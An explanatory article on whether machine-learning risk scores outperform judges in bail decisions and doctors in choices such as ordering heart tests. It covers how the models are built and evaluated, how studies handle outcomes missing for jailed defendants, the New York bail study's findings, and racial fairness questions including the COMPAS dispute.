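# When machine learning beats expert judgment in bail and medical treatment, and why the gains are hard to explain

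## The decisions at issue and the algorithms tested on them

A judge has to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial without knowing whether that person would come back to court if released, and a doctor has to decide whether to order a heart test without knowing whether the patient's arteries are blocked. Over roughly the past decade, economists and computer scientists have trained algorithms on large sets of past cases to predict these unknowns. They have often found that decisions based on the predictions would have turned out better than the ones the judges and doctors made. It has been much harder to explain what the experts got wrong, or why a model gave a particular person the score it did.

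### A bail decision

In July 2023 Jeffrey Zimmerman, a judge in the Bronx, had to decide on bail for a man whom prosecutors accused of firing a gun at three others. The man could raise $1,200. In *‘A Confusing Mess’*, a trimmed version of the opinion, Zimmerman called that sum "plainly insufficient to incentivize his return to court". He was predicting how the man would behave over the coming months with $1,200 at stake.

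A US defendant normally comes before a judge within 24 to 48 hours of arrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, list the judge's usual choices: release on a promise to return, release with conditions such as a location monitor, release on cash bail, or no release. The amount of information the judge has varies a good deal. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe four Utah counties where the first decision involves no live hearing, and nobody speaks for the defendant or the prosecution. The judge logs in to an online system, reads the charges and a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer, and can choose to run a criminal history search.

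In most of the United States, judges may weigh both whether defendants will return to court and whether they endanger other people, but in New York they may weigh only the first. When the legislature codified the bail law in 1971, it rejected a provision for jailing people whom judges considered dangerous (City & State, 2023). That limit has survived the 2019 bail reform and its later amendments. New York is therefore a convenient place to compare judges with an algorithm, because judges may consider only the risk that defendants won't return, and the courts keep records that bear on it.

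The limit is not clear-cut, though. The New York State Senate's *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*, the bail statute as amended in 2023, requires the court to consider the charges, the defendant's convictions, any earlier flight from prosecution and the defendant's finances. It also lists the defendant's history with firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, and these last two factors look like evidence of danger. Zimmerman concluded that they make sense only on the assumption that dangerous people are less likely to return to court. Researchers could test that assumption against records of past defendants.

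Failing to return to court can also mean different things. In *People v Ayala*, published on FindLaw, another Bronx judge, Wanda Licitra, noted that the defendant had missed some court dates but that prosecutors had offered nothing to suggest he was fleeing prosecution. A person can miss a hearing because of a work shift or a mix-up over dates. Researchers usually use a cruder measure, failure to appear, which means that a released defendant missed a required court date. Failure to appear is fairly uncommon. New York Focus' *Judge Frees Man From Rikers in Exceptional Decision* (2022) cites a report from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, that fewer than one in ten defendants missed any court date in 2020, though the pandemic disrupted the courts that year.

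The statute also requires the judge to give the basis for the choice on the record or in writing. Most judges do this aloud, and Licitra departed from usual practice by publishing a written opinion on bail, according to New York Focus.

### A patient with chest pain

A typical patient might be a 61-year-old woman who comes to an emergency room with a tight chest and some nausea. Her symptoms could come from a blockage in the heart's arteries, but also from heartburn, a strained muscle or a panic attack. The doctor has her age, her medical history, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity and a blood test for damaged heart muscle, all of which can look unremarkable in someone with a dangerous blockage.

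To learn more, the doctor can order a stress test, which records how the heart copes with exertion, or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the arteries and injects a dye that shows up on X-rays. Catheterization is more conclusive, but it is expensive and carries a small risk of bleeding and other injury. The patient gains little from it except reassurance if her arteries are clear, but she could die if they are blocked and she goes home untested. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on how likely it is to find a blockage, which the doctor has to estimate before ordering it.

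Doctors, too, sometimes have to decide on treatment before they have a test result. When a patient has the symptoms of a urinary tract infection, a laboratory may need a couple of days to grow and identify bacteria from the sample. The doctor can prescribe an antibiotic now, which does no good if there is no bacterial infection and adds to the spread of resistant bacteria, or can wait, which leaves a real infection untreated. Unlike the New York judge, the doctor is free to consider almost anything that affects the patient's welfare, including whether she is too frail for the treatment that a positive test would call for, or doesn't want it.

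Prediction is only part of either decision. A bail score normally estimates what will happen if the judge releases the defendant without bail, and Imai and colleagues object that this omits the effect of bail itself. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail might cut that chance to 10% for one of them and leave it unchanged, or even raise it, for the other. The case for bail would then differ between them even though their risk scores are identical. Similarly, a patient can be at high risk of dying and have nothing to gain from a heart procedure. Someone also has to decide how bad a night in jail or an unneeded catheterization is, and data on missed court dates can't settle that.

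### How a model learns a risk score

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is for one person. To build one, researchers need past cases for which they know both the facts available at the time of the decision and the outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that this involves two algorithms. A training algorithm uses the past cases to produce a prediction algorithm, which takes in the facts about a new person and returns a score. Researchers must also specify how heavily each kind of error counts during training.

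A flexible model can mistake chance patterns in its data for real ones, which statisticians call overfitting. If the only three 34-year-olds in the file with two old burglary convictions all happened to miss court, the model may treat that combination as a warning sign. Researchers usually guard against this by training the model on one part of the file and measuring its performance on a separate part. This works only where outcomes exist, and a defendant who stayed in jail had no chance to miss a court date. These missing outcomes are the main difficulty in comparing algorithms with judges.

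Two kinds of model matter most for bail. One is the points table, and the best-known American example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight criminal history factors. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the whole calculation. The PSA produces separate results for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. The failure-to-appear score uses only four of the factors:

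| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A second table converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. A man of 21 with a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year has 4 points, which gives a score of 4 out of 6 for failure to appear. Age doesn't affect that score, but being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the total for new arrest. His total there is 7, which gives a score of 5. At 23 he would have had 5 points and a score of 4. Each jurisdiction sets its own policy for turning scores into recommended release conditions, and the judge can check every step by hand.

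The Public Safety Assessment is simple, but it was originally developed from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

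The other kind of model is a set of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a short series of questions that sorts people into groups and gives each group a number. A boosted model starts from a crude guess and adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. If 20 of 100 released defendants missed court, the model starts by giving everyone a score of 0.20. The training program then searches for the question that best separates people whose score is too low from those whose score is too high. Suppose that question is whether the defendant had missed court before. Of the 40 defendants who had, 14 missed it again (35%), compared with 6 of the 60 who had not (10%). The first guess was therefore 15 percentage points too low for the first group and 10 too high for the second.

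The program corrects only part of each error, say a tenth, which moves the two groups to 0.215 and 0.19. A second tree then fits the errors that remain, maybe by splitting on age, and so on for hundreds of rounds. One person's final score is the sum of the first guess and hundreds of small corrections. (Real software usually does this arithmetic on a transformed scale that keeps every score between 0 and 1.)

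The added complexity of boosted trees lets them account for combinations of factors. In a points table, a pending charge normally adds the same number of points whoever the defendant is. The PSA's designers included one exception, an extra point toward the violence score when the current offense is violent and the defendant is 20 or younger. Boosted trees can find many such combinations in the data without anyone having thought of them first, but the resulting model is far too long for a judge to read.

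Courts mostly use the older kind of algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use for this sort of criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Boosted trees appear instead in research that compares decisions after the fact, including the 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They are still commonly used in such research. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, a 2026 study of police stops, uses them to estimate the risk that a person is carrying a weapon. Studies that find an algorithm would have beaten judges have therefore usually tested a model that no judge had seen.

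### What makes a score good

Counting correct predictions is a poor test when the bad outcome is rare. If fewer than one defendant in ten misses court, a rule that predicts everyone will return is right more than nine times in ten but identifies none of those who will miss court. Researchers rely more on AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two defendants who missed court had scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three who appeared had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair one defendant from each group, and the one who missed court has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

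Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. At an AUC of 0.64, if one defendant goes on to have the predicted outcome and another does not, the tool ranks the wrong one as riskier more than a third of the time.

Calibration measures whether the scores match the actual rates, which AUC can't show because it depends only on the order of the scores. If 200 defendants each have a score of 10%, about 20 of them should miss court. If 40 do, the score understates their risk by half. Halving every score in a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged but make every estimate wrong. That matters a lot to a judge or doctor who must weigh a probability against a possible harm. According to the same review, very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

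Even a well-ordered, well-calibrated score needs a cutoff before it can guide a decision. If a court releases everyone with a predicted risk below 30% instead of below 20%, the release rate (the share of defendants who go free before trial) rises, but so does the number of released defendants who miss court. People have to choose the cutoff based on their values, because the model only predicts risk.

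### Prediction, comparison and use

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that bear on whether a court should use a score: whether the score predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the expert does, and whether decisions improve when the expert sees it. A yes to one does not settle the others. A score with a respectable AUC may still predict less accurately than an experienced judge, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that some algorithms in criminal justice proved no more accurate than the judges whose errors they were meant to correct. A more accurate score won't change decisions if the judge ignores it, and could do harm if the judge follows it in the wrong cases.

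Algorithms are hard to compare with experts because the two use different information. The algorithm has the recorded data, while the judge has much of that plus private information, facts that never reach the file, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge is also prone to noise, meaning variation in decisions that is unrelated to the outcome, with fatigue one possible source. The extra information should help the judge and the noise should hurt, but nobody can tell which effect is larger without data. Experts also rarely write down their predictions. As an exception, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the correlation between these predictions and what the defendants did over the next 20 years was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation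 and 1 a perfect one.

Psychologists were arguing about whether formulas predict better than experts for decades before machine learning arrived. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgment with simple formulas that used data about the same people, and the formulas generally did as well or better. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, found the formal method almost always equal or superior. Its advantage was modest, however. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put it at about 10% in accuracy on average, with formulas substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The older evidence from criminal justice was also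 weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews in 2021 and judged that 89% of the underlying studies had serious methodological problems. Many had used legal decisions as a stand-in for predictions, without measuring anyone's predictions directly. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then pooled 31 studies that did compare the two directly, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools still predicted offending better, which is good evidence that they outperform human forecasts, at least for reoffending. The large bail studies mostly have to use decisions as a stand-in too, because court files record the judge's decision but not the forecast behind it.

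## How expert and algorithm are compared when outcomes are missing

Court files can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is a more serious gap than the missing forecasts. Hospital records have a similar gap, because a patient who never had a heart test has no result. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the working-paper version of the 2018 bail study, calls this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that researchers train a model to predict, and these labels are selective because the expert's decision determines which of them exist.

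### Why similar people can't always fill the gap

Because outcomes are missing for detained defendants, a model trained on released defendants estimates how often people with a given record miss court when a judge has chosen to release them. That can differ from how often everyone with the same record would miss court if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) draws this distinction.

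Missing outcomes also limit any test of the model, but only where the model is more lenient than the human. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes running into this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made small loans. He could look up whether a borrower had repaid if the loan officers had approved someone the model would have refused, but there was no loan to check if they had refused someone the model would have approved. Likewise, researchers can check a recommendation to jail someone whom the judge released, but not a recommendation to release someone whom the judge jailed.

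The obvious remedy is imputation, which means filling in each missing outcome from similar people whose outcomes are known. If 10% of released defendants with a certain record missed court, researchers assume that 10% of jailed defendants with that record would have missed it too. This is reasonable if the judge knew only what is in the file, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the judge had information that isn't in the file.

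Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose a judge sees 200 young defendants with identical records, and 50 of them have a tattoo that isn't recorded in the file. The judge jails those 50 and releases the other 150, of whom 15 (10%) miss court. Imputation applies the same 10% rate to the jailed 50, which adds 5 missed dates, for a total of 20 if all 200 were released. But if 30 of the 50 would really have missed court, the true total is 45. The judge would then appear to have jailed 50 low-risk people for no reason, and an algorithm that recommended releasing them would wrongly appear to do better.

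### Aims that the score leaves out

Even when every outcome is known, a judge who releases a high-risk defendant hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The judge may know that the defendant is likely to miss court and still think it wrong to jail the only parent of three small children. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "omitted payoffs" for goals such as the children's welfare, which the expert pursues but the algorithm was not trained to predict.

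Researchers chose to study bail partly because the law leaves judges less room to pursue goals other than preventing the outcome an algorithm predicts. In sentencing, judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, so an algorithm that predicted reoffending better than they did wouldn't show that their sentences were wrong. Bail judges may still have other aims in practice, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. Researchers can check some of these directly, for example by testing whether a rule that reduces missed court dates would also lead to more arrests for violence or put a larger share of Black defendants in jail. It is much harder to rule out an aim that the case file doesn't record, like keeping a family together.

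### Comparing a lenient judge with a strict one

A judge who releases many risky people might be bad at predicting risk, or might think jail is so harmful that only a very high risk justifies it. It is hard to tell which from one judge's decisions. But suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge hear similar cases. If both rank defendants accurately and care only about risk, the strict judge should jail everyone the lenient one would, plus the riskiest of the people the lenient one would release. Researchers can check whether the extra people the strict judge jails are in fact the riskiest of that group, and whether an algorithm would have picked better. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced this method and called it contraction, because it starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group.

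This comparison works only if the two judges' caseloads are alike. In New York City, the judge who hears a case is more or less whoever is working in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore group cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and compare judges only within a group. They use 577 groups, each with at least five judges, and the groups average 909 cases. Within them, defendants' recorded characteristics didn't vary systematically with the leniency of the judge. Nobody can check unrecorded characteristics this way, but those should balance out too if chance decides which judge a defendant gets.

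In an invented example, judges A and B each get 1,000 similar defendants. A releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. B releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. Researchers use an algorithm trained on other cases to find the 100 riskiest people among A's 900, and 45 of them missed court. If the court had also jailed those 100, 800 people would have gone free and 90 would have missed court.

| Who decides | Released | Jailed | Missed court |
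|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 100 | 135 |
| Judge B | 800 | 200 | 110 |
| Judge A, then the algorithm | 800 | 200 | 90 |

The last two rows have the same release rate, but the last has 20 fewer missed dates. Every outcome in the calculation is on file because A released all 900 people. B jailed 100 more people than A, which prevented 25 missed dates. Jailing 100 of A's releases at random would have prevented about 15, and jailing the 100 the algorithm picked would have prevented 45. The court could have matched B's 110 missed dates by jailing only about 56 of the algorithm's 100 picks.

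Real studies need far more than 1,000 defendants per judge, because with that number a gap of 20 or more would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the two ways of deciding were equally good. The method also assumes that judges affect court attendance only by releasing or jailing people. If A also tended to order closer supervision, for instance, some of the difference between A's and B's results would come from the supervision.

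The last row also combines the choices of A and the algorithm. If A is unusually good at noticing danger signs that aren't in the file, some of the credit belongs to A. Kleinberg and colleagues test for this by training a model on the people released by the most lenient judges and applying it to the people released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had been better at screening out hidden risks, the people they released would be safer than others with similar files, and the model would predict too few missed court dates for the people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right on average, so special skill among the lenient judges probably doesn't explain the result.

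### The people whom even the lenient judge jails

The comparison can show that a court would do well to jail certain people whom A released, but not that it could safely release any of the 100 people whom A jailed. In practice this leaves out many defendants, because even the most lenient fifth of New York judges jailed 17.1% of them. There are also defendants whom no judge can release. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

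An algorithm that ranked everyone from scratch would probably recommend releasing some of these people. Suppose the court ranks all 1,000 of A's defendants by score and releases the 800 with the lowest scores. A released 740 of those 800, and 75 of the 740 missed court. A jailed the other 60. If similar released people missed court 10% of the time, imputation adds 6 missed dates, for a total of 81. If we assume nothing about how the 60 would have behaved, the total could be anywhere from 75 to 135. These worst-case bounds are too wide to show whether the algorithm would do better or worse than B, who had 110. D'Amour explains that the width of the bounds depends on how often the expert says no and the algorithm would say yes, which here is 6% of the time.

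Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, put the common approaches into one formula. For people with a given record, the true risk is

r + j × d

where r is the rate of missed dates among those released, j is the share jailed, and d is how much higher the rate would have been among the jailed than among the released. In the tattoo example this is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 22.5%, which matches the 45 missed dates out of 200. Simple imputation sets d to zero. Worst-case bounds let d take any value that keeps the jailed group's rate between 0 and 100%. In between, a researcher might assume that the jailed would have missed court at most three times as often as similar released people. For the 60 people above, that allows at most 18 missed dates and a total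 of 93, which still beats B. In fact the algorithm would stay ahead unless at least 35 of the 60 missed court, which is nearly six times the imputed rate. A reader can then judge whether A's private information could plausibly be that good.

Kleinberg and colleagues ran a similar test for New York. When they assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear, 58.3% of their estimated reduction in missed court dates remained. This test is severe but not a full worst case, because they still imputed outcomes for people whom only the stricter judges jailed.

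Near-random assignment can also narrow the range, because A's records contain information about the people B jailed. Of A's 1,000 defendants, at least 135 and at most 235 would have missed court if all of them had gone free. B's defendants are similar, so the same should be roughly true of them. Since 110 of the people B released missed court, between 25 and 125 of the 200 people B jailed would have done so. That range, 12.5% to 62.5%, is still wide, but B's records alone would allow anything from 0 to 100%.

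Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extrapolate to an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Judge B releases 80% of defendants, and 13.75% of those released miss court. Judge A releases 90%, and 15% miss court. A straight line through these two points reaches 16.25% at a release rate of 100%, which would mean that 27 or 28 of the 100 defendants A jailed would have missed court. This method gives a single number instead of a range, but it assumes the trend continues where there are no data. Arnold and colleagues fit both straight lines and curves to data from many judges.

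In medicine, later events can supply some of the missing evidence. An untested patient who goes home may later return with a heart attack, whereas a jailed defendant has almost no chance to miss court. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such an event as a proxy for the missing test result, assuming it is as informative about untested patients as about tested ones. Hospitals can also have something close to random assignment, for example through the shift or day of the week when a patient happens to arrive.

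### What bounds can and can't settle

Bounds also help with omitted payoffs. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows when researchers can conclude that an expert is making systematic prediction mistakes. They first have to specify which recorded facts, such as age or the seriousness of the charge, might affect how much a judge minds jailing someone. Among defendants alike in those respects, a judge who predicts accurately should jail those above some level of risk and release those below it. Suppose that, among young defendants on minor charges, the released people with the highest risk scores missed court 45% of the time, while the jailed people with the lowest scores would have missed it at most 30% of the time. No cutoff is consistent with both rates, whatever private information the judge had.

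Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, apply this test to the 25 judges with the most cases and conclude that at least 20% of them make such mistakes. The conclusion depends on which facts they allow to affect judges' preferences. If a judge could have a different cutoff for every combination of facts, any set of decisions would pass the test. Rambachan and Ludwig also acknowledge that the result could be misleading if unrecorded family circumstances made judges reluctant to jail people who were also more likely to miss court.

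For some policies, near-random assignment alone tells us almost nothing. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) consider a quota that would require the stricter 90% of New York judges to release as many people as the most lenient 10% do. Judges often disagree about who is risky, so the stricter ones might meet the quota by releasing people whom no judge, however lenient, had released before. The bounds on how those people would behave are then completely uninformative. Kolesár and colleagues get useful bounds only by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree. They base the limit on panels in São Paulo whose members ruled on the same cases, so they are assuming that New York bail judges disagree about as often as those panels did.

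Comparing two sets of human decisions is easier. Suppose that the same unknown number T of each judge's 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. The 100 people A jailed then include T − 135 who would have missed court and 235 − T who would have come back. For B, the same calculation gives 310 − T who would have come back. Subtracting A's number from B's cancels T and shows that B jailed 75 more such people than A.

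Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this fact in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the Public Safety Assessment's (PSA) recommendation in some cases and not in others. They can calculate exactly how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, but can only put bounds on how the PSA would have performed alone. In 9.4% of the cases without a recommendation, the judge set cash bail when the PSA would have advised against it, and these cases create the uncertainty. In another 20.7%, the PSA would have been harsher than the judge, and the outcomes were recorded.

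### Two papers from 2026

A court might also want to know whether a better algorithm exists than the one it has. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier of best achievable trade-offs between accuracy for each of two groups and fairness between them. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm improves on it in one respect without doing worse in another. Missing labels make both the frontier and the current algorithm's position relative to it uncertain.

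Even when outcomes are missing, researchers can sometimes show that an algorithm makes more errors than necessary. Suppose a court's algorithm recommends releasing people with profile P and jailing people with profile Q, and there are 100 of each. Judges released 90 from each group, and 60 of the released P's missed court but only 9 of the released Q's did. Whatever the ten jailed people in each group would have done, at least 60 P's and at most 19 Q's would miss court if everyone were released. Swapping the two recommendations would reduce errors without changing the number of people released. If the two profiles have the same racial mix and the pattern holds within each race, the swap would make the algorithm more accurate for each race and leave the gap in release rates between races unchanged.

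Liu and colleagues give a general test for whether an algorithm could be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they show how to construct a single alternative that is better under every possible set. This result applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar release rates. They can locate the frontier exactly only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics. Private information would violate that assumption. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they are still working on software and applications to real data.

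Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, look at how much the treatment of missing outcomes matters when someone builds a model. They use 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail have a missed court date on record, for the obvious reason that they were in jail. Steging and Zbiegień call such labels indeterminate. They include cases where the judge set bail but the defendant didn't pay it, although they admit that one could classify these differently. They then train three kinds of model with five ways of handling the indeterminate cases:

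| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcomes | Jailed defendants would have come back if released |
| Count every jailed defendant as a missed date | Jailed defendants would all have missed court |
| Leave the jailed defendants out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome |
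| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released people | The file is good enough to show who is similar |

The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, although the third and fourth methods gave nearly identical results. All the models were weak, with predictions correlating at only about 0.1 with known outcomes, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a better one. Testing can't show which method is right, because the outcomes needed to check don't exist. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two methods as lower and upper bounds, to see how much a prediction depends on what is assumed about the missing outcomes. They also raise a legal problem with filling in outcomes. A defendant can dispute a record of a missed court date, perhaps by showing that the court sent the notice to the wrong address, but cannot prove what would have happened if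 the judge had released them.

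## Bail: what the comparison with judges found

The main evidence that an algorithm could improve on bail judges comes from New York City, where Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. They trained boosted trees to predict failure to appear from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They then tested the model on 110,938 cases held out from training.

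The study often calls the outcome "crime", but in the New York results this mostly means failure to appear in court. A finding of "24.7% less crime" therefore refers to missed court dates, not robberies.

A local nonprofit already gave the New York judges a recommendation based on a six-item statistical checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address or an open criminal case. The checklist predicted only modestly well, and judges seem to have given it little weight.

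### Whom the judges released and jailed

The model predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had, on average, a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. The model overstated the risk somewhat, but even if judges used private information to choose whom to release from this group, the people they chose were still very risky.

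Judges might have meant to jail some of these defendants but set bail that they unexpectedly managed to pay. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by looking only at people whom judges released without bail. The riskiest 1% of that group missed court 59.2% of the time, so misjudging what defendants could afford doesn't explain the pattern.

The comparison of lenient and strict judges suggests that judges were not knowingly accepting the risk of releasing high-risk defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth did. All of these extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The others were spread across the rest of the risk range.

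On average, the four stricter fifths of judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13 points more.

The model behind these results was not especially accurate, with an AUC of 0.707. That is within the range reviewers have found for simple pretrial tools, although AUCs from different groups of defendants aren't strictly comparable. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the gain depends on how well the judges rank people as well as on how well the model does. Even a weak model would help if judges released people at random, but no model could improve on a perfect ranking.

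### How large the gains might be

The simplest policy would warn judges when they are about to release someone whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. This only adds detentions, so estimating its effect requires no imputed outcomes. If judges obeyed every warning, jailing one more defendant in a hundred would reduce missed court dates by nearly 5%. With the cutoff at a predicted risk of about 40%, the jailing rate would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8%.

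A more ambitious policy would rank all defendants by risk and jail those at the top, which means releasing some people whom judges jailed. The published study estimates that this could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% at the same release rate, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. A court could have either gain in full, but not both at once. For every 1,000 defendants, the estimates work out roughly as follows:

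| Who decides | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, with as many missed dates | 153 | 113 |

The last two rows depend partly on imputed outcomes. Most of the improvement in the second row comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are on record. The third row depends more on how jailed people would have behaved if released. Even if everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates imply gains of about 14% and 19%, which are still large for a policy that would cost very little to run.

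Several other checks also favored the algorithm. It beat each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so a few bad judges don't account for the result. The gains were similar when it had to match the city's actual release rate in every three-month period, which accounts for times when the jails were full. The gains were at least as large when the researchers trained the model on cases through 2012 and tested it on the first months of 2013.

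All of these simulations assume that judges always follow the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues present them as a base case and say that only trials could show the actual effect. Judges might override good recommendations, or they might catch the algorithm's mistakes and do better than it would alone.

### Violence and race

In the simulation, ranking people by their risk of missing court reduced rearrests as well as missed court dates. At the same release rate, rearrests fell by 11.1% overall, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery fell by 13.3%. A model trained specifically on those three crimes could reduce rearrests for them by 57.3% and still do better than the judges on court attendance.

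The data don't cover family or employment, which judges may care about for their own sake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore turn to indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, where researchers randomly chose 8 of 16 judges to receive guidelines based on predicted risk. The judges who received the guidelines released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have had no reason to change. This evidence is fairly weak, because judges might also follow an official guideline to protect themselves from blame.

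Racial disparities in criminal justice were a more pressing worry. The law professor Bernard Harcourt had predicted in 2010 that risk tools would significantly worsen them. In the New York data, Black and Hispanic people were about 82% of defendants and 88.9% of those whom judges jailed. If the algorithm had jailed the same number of people, they would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, with slightly more Black people and slightly fewer Hispanic people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this difference very small given the sampling error.

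They then had the algorithm rank White, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and stop jailing Black and Hispanic defendants when it reached the number that judges had jailed. The reduction in missed court dates was almost as large as without this limit. A stricter version kept each minority group's share of the jail population from exceeding its share of defendants, and it still resulted in fewer missed dates than the judges' decisions.

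Only the constrained versions of the algorithm support the claim that it could reduce racial disparities. Leaving race out of the model wasn't enough, and a court applying the constraint would have to consider race when setting the cutoff.

### The national data

To see whether New York was unusual, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of these counties let judges consider danger to the public, so the model predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Judges released 52.5% of the riskiest 1%, not far below their overall release rate of about 61%. Of the riskiest defendants they released, 76.6% missed court or were rearrested.

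The simulated gains were smaller than in New York. The algorithm could reduce these bad outcomes by 18.8% at the same release rate, or reduce jailing by 24.5% without increasing them. The evidence is also weaker. The files don't identify the judges, which rules out comparing strict judges with lenient ones, so the estimates depend more heavily on imputation.

### Biased arrest data and the COMPAS dispute

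Rearrest is also a more troubling outcome to predict than a missed court date, because it depends on the police as well as the defendant. Suppose 30% of defendants from each of two neighborhoods commit a crime while awaiting trial, but police catch half of the offenders in one neighborhood and a third in the other. The rearrest rates will be 15% and 10%. A model trained on these data will rate people from the first neighborhood as riskier, and testing won't expose the mistake because the test data reflect the same difference in policing.

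The reply is that the main outcome in New York is failure to appear, which doesn't depend on whom the police choose to stop. Judges also see the same arrest records as the algorithm, so biased policing can distort their decisions too.

This is a good reply to concerns about the outcome, but the model still uses criminal records as an input. If police arrest Black people for things they overlook in White people, a given record may be a weaker sign of risk for a Black defendant. A model that isn't given the defendant's race can't adjust for this. The reply is also weaker for the national results, where the outcome includes rearrest.

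The best-known dispute about race and risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in the United States to predict reoffending. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, into scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were almost twice as likely to have been labeled low risk.

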